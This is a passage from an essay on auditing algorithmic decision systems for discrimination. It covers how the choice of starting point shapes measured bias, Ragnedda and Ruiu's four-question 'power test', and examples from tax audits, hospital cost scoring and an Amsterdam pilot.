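Someone still has to choose the method's starting point. Bohren and colleagues describe three economists who study the same clinic. The first gives the doctor identical files for Black and white patients, and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical things, and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because the nurse records their answers differently. The third compares patients with the same cancer status, and finds much larger discrimination against Black patients, who are less likely to know whether their parents had cancer because their families had less contact with doctors.

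All three economists are right about what they measured. If the analysis starts from the doctor's file, none of the discrimination can be systemic. If researchers assume that the groups were equal before any of the decisions they study, the whole gap counts as discrimination. The choice of starting point depends on which inequalities someone thinks the clinic should answer for or can change. The third economist also needs to know who has cancer, which means testing patients the doctor didn't send for screening.

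Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably also object that the model treats each person's group as a label that stays fixed through every decision. The method tracks the effects of social conditions from one decision to the next, but it doesn't examine how those conditions give the groups their meaning.

### Testing who set the objective

If the mathematics cannot determine the outcome and the starting point, so that someone has to choose them, an audit could examine who made those choices. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) propose this for any system with serious consequences. They argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective.

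Their test has four questions. The first is who defined the problem, including what alternatives they considered and why they thought the label represented the real goal. The second is who controls the data and the model, and whether a public body could leave its supplier without losing essential services. The third is who benefits and who is burdened by errors, such as applicants who spend time on appeals. The last is who can challenge a decision and get it corrected.

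Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to add these questions to existing procedures instead of creating a new agency. The European Union's AI Act, for example, already requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the people affected "where appropriate".

Asking the first question in the tax case would have required the IRS to explain why its audits concentrated on overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. It had a reason, since auditing claimants with businesses cost far more, but Congress and the public could then have debated whether the saving justified the racial disparity.

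The hospital case is less clear. The developers could have written that cost was the industry's standard measure and that the programme was meant to save money. An auditor might have accepted this explanation, because it was true. The power test can identify a choice that deserves checking, but someone still had to compare patients' scores with their health to show that cost was a poor measure of need.

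Ragnedda and Ruiu's proposal overlaps with what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, although Kleinberg and colleagues are much more optimistic about algorithms. Both proposals require institutions to record the outcome they chose and to let outsiders question it. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly have in mind a lawsuit after a decision, whereas Ragnedda and Ruiu want the people affected to influence the objective before anyone uses the system.

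The Amsterdam case shows why "influence" needs a clear definition. The city removed some variables at its Participation Council's urging, but went ahead with the pilot after the council had asked it to end the experiment. An auditor using the power test could have recorded the objection, but the pilot could still have gone ahead unchanged unless the council had the right to stop the project or at least to require a public answer.
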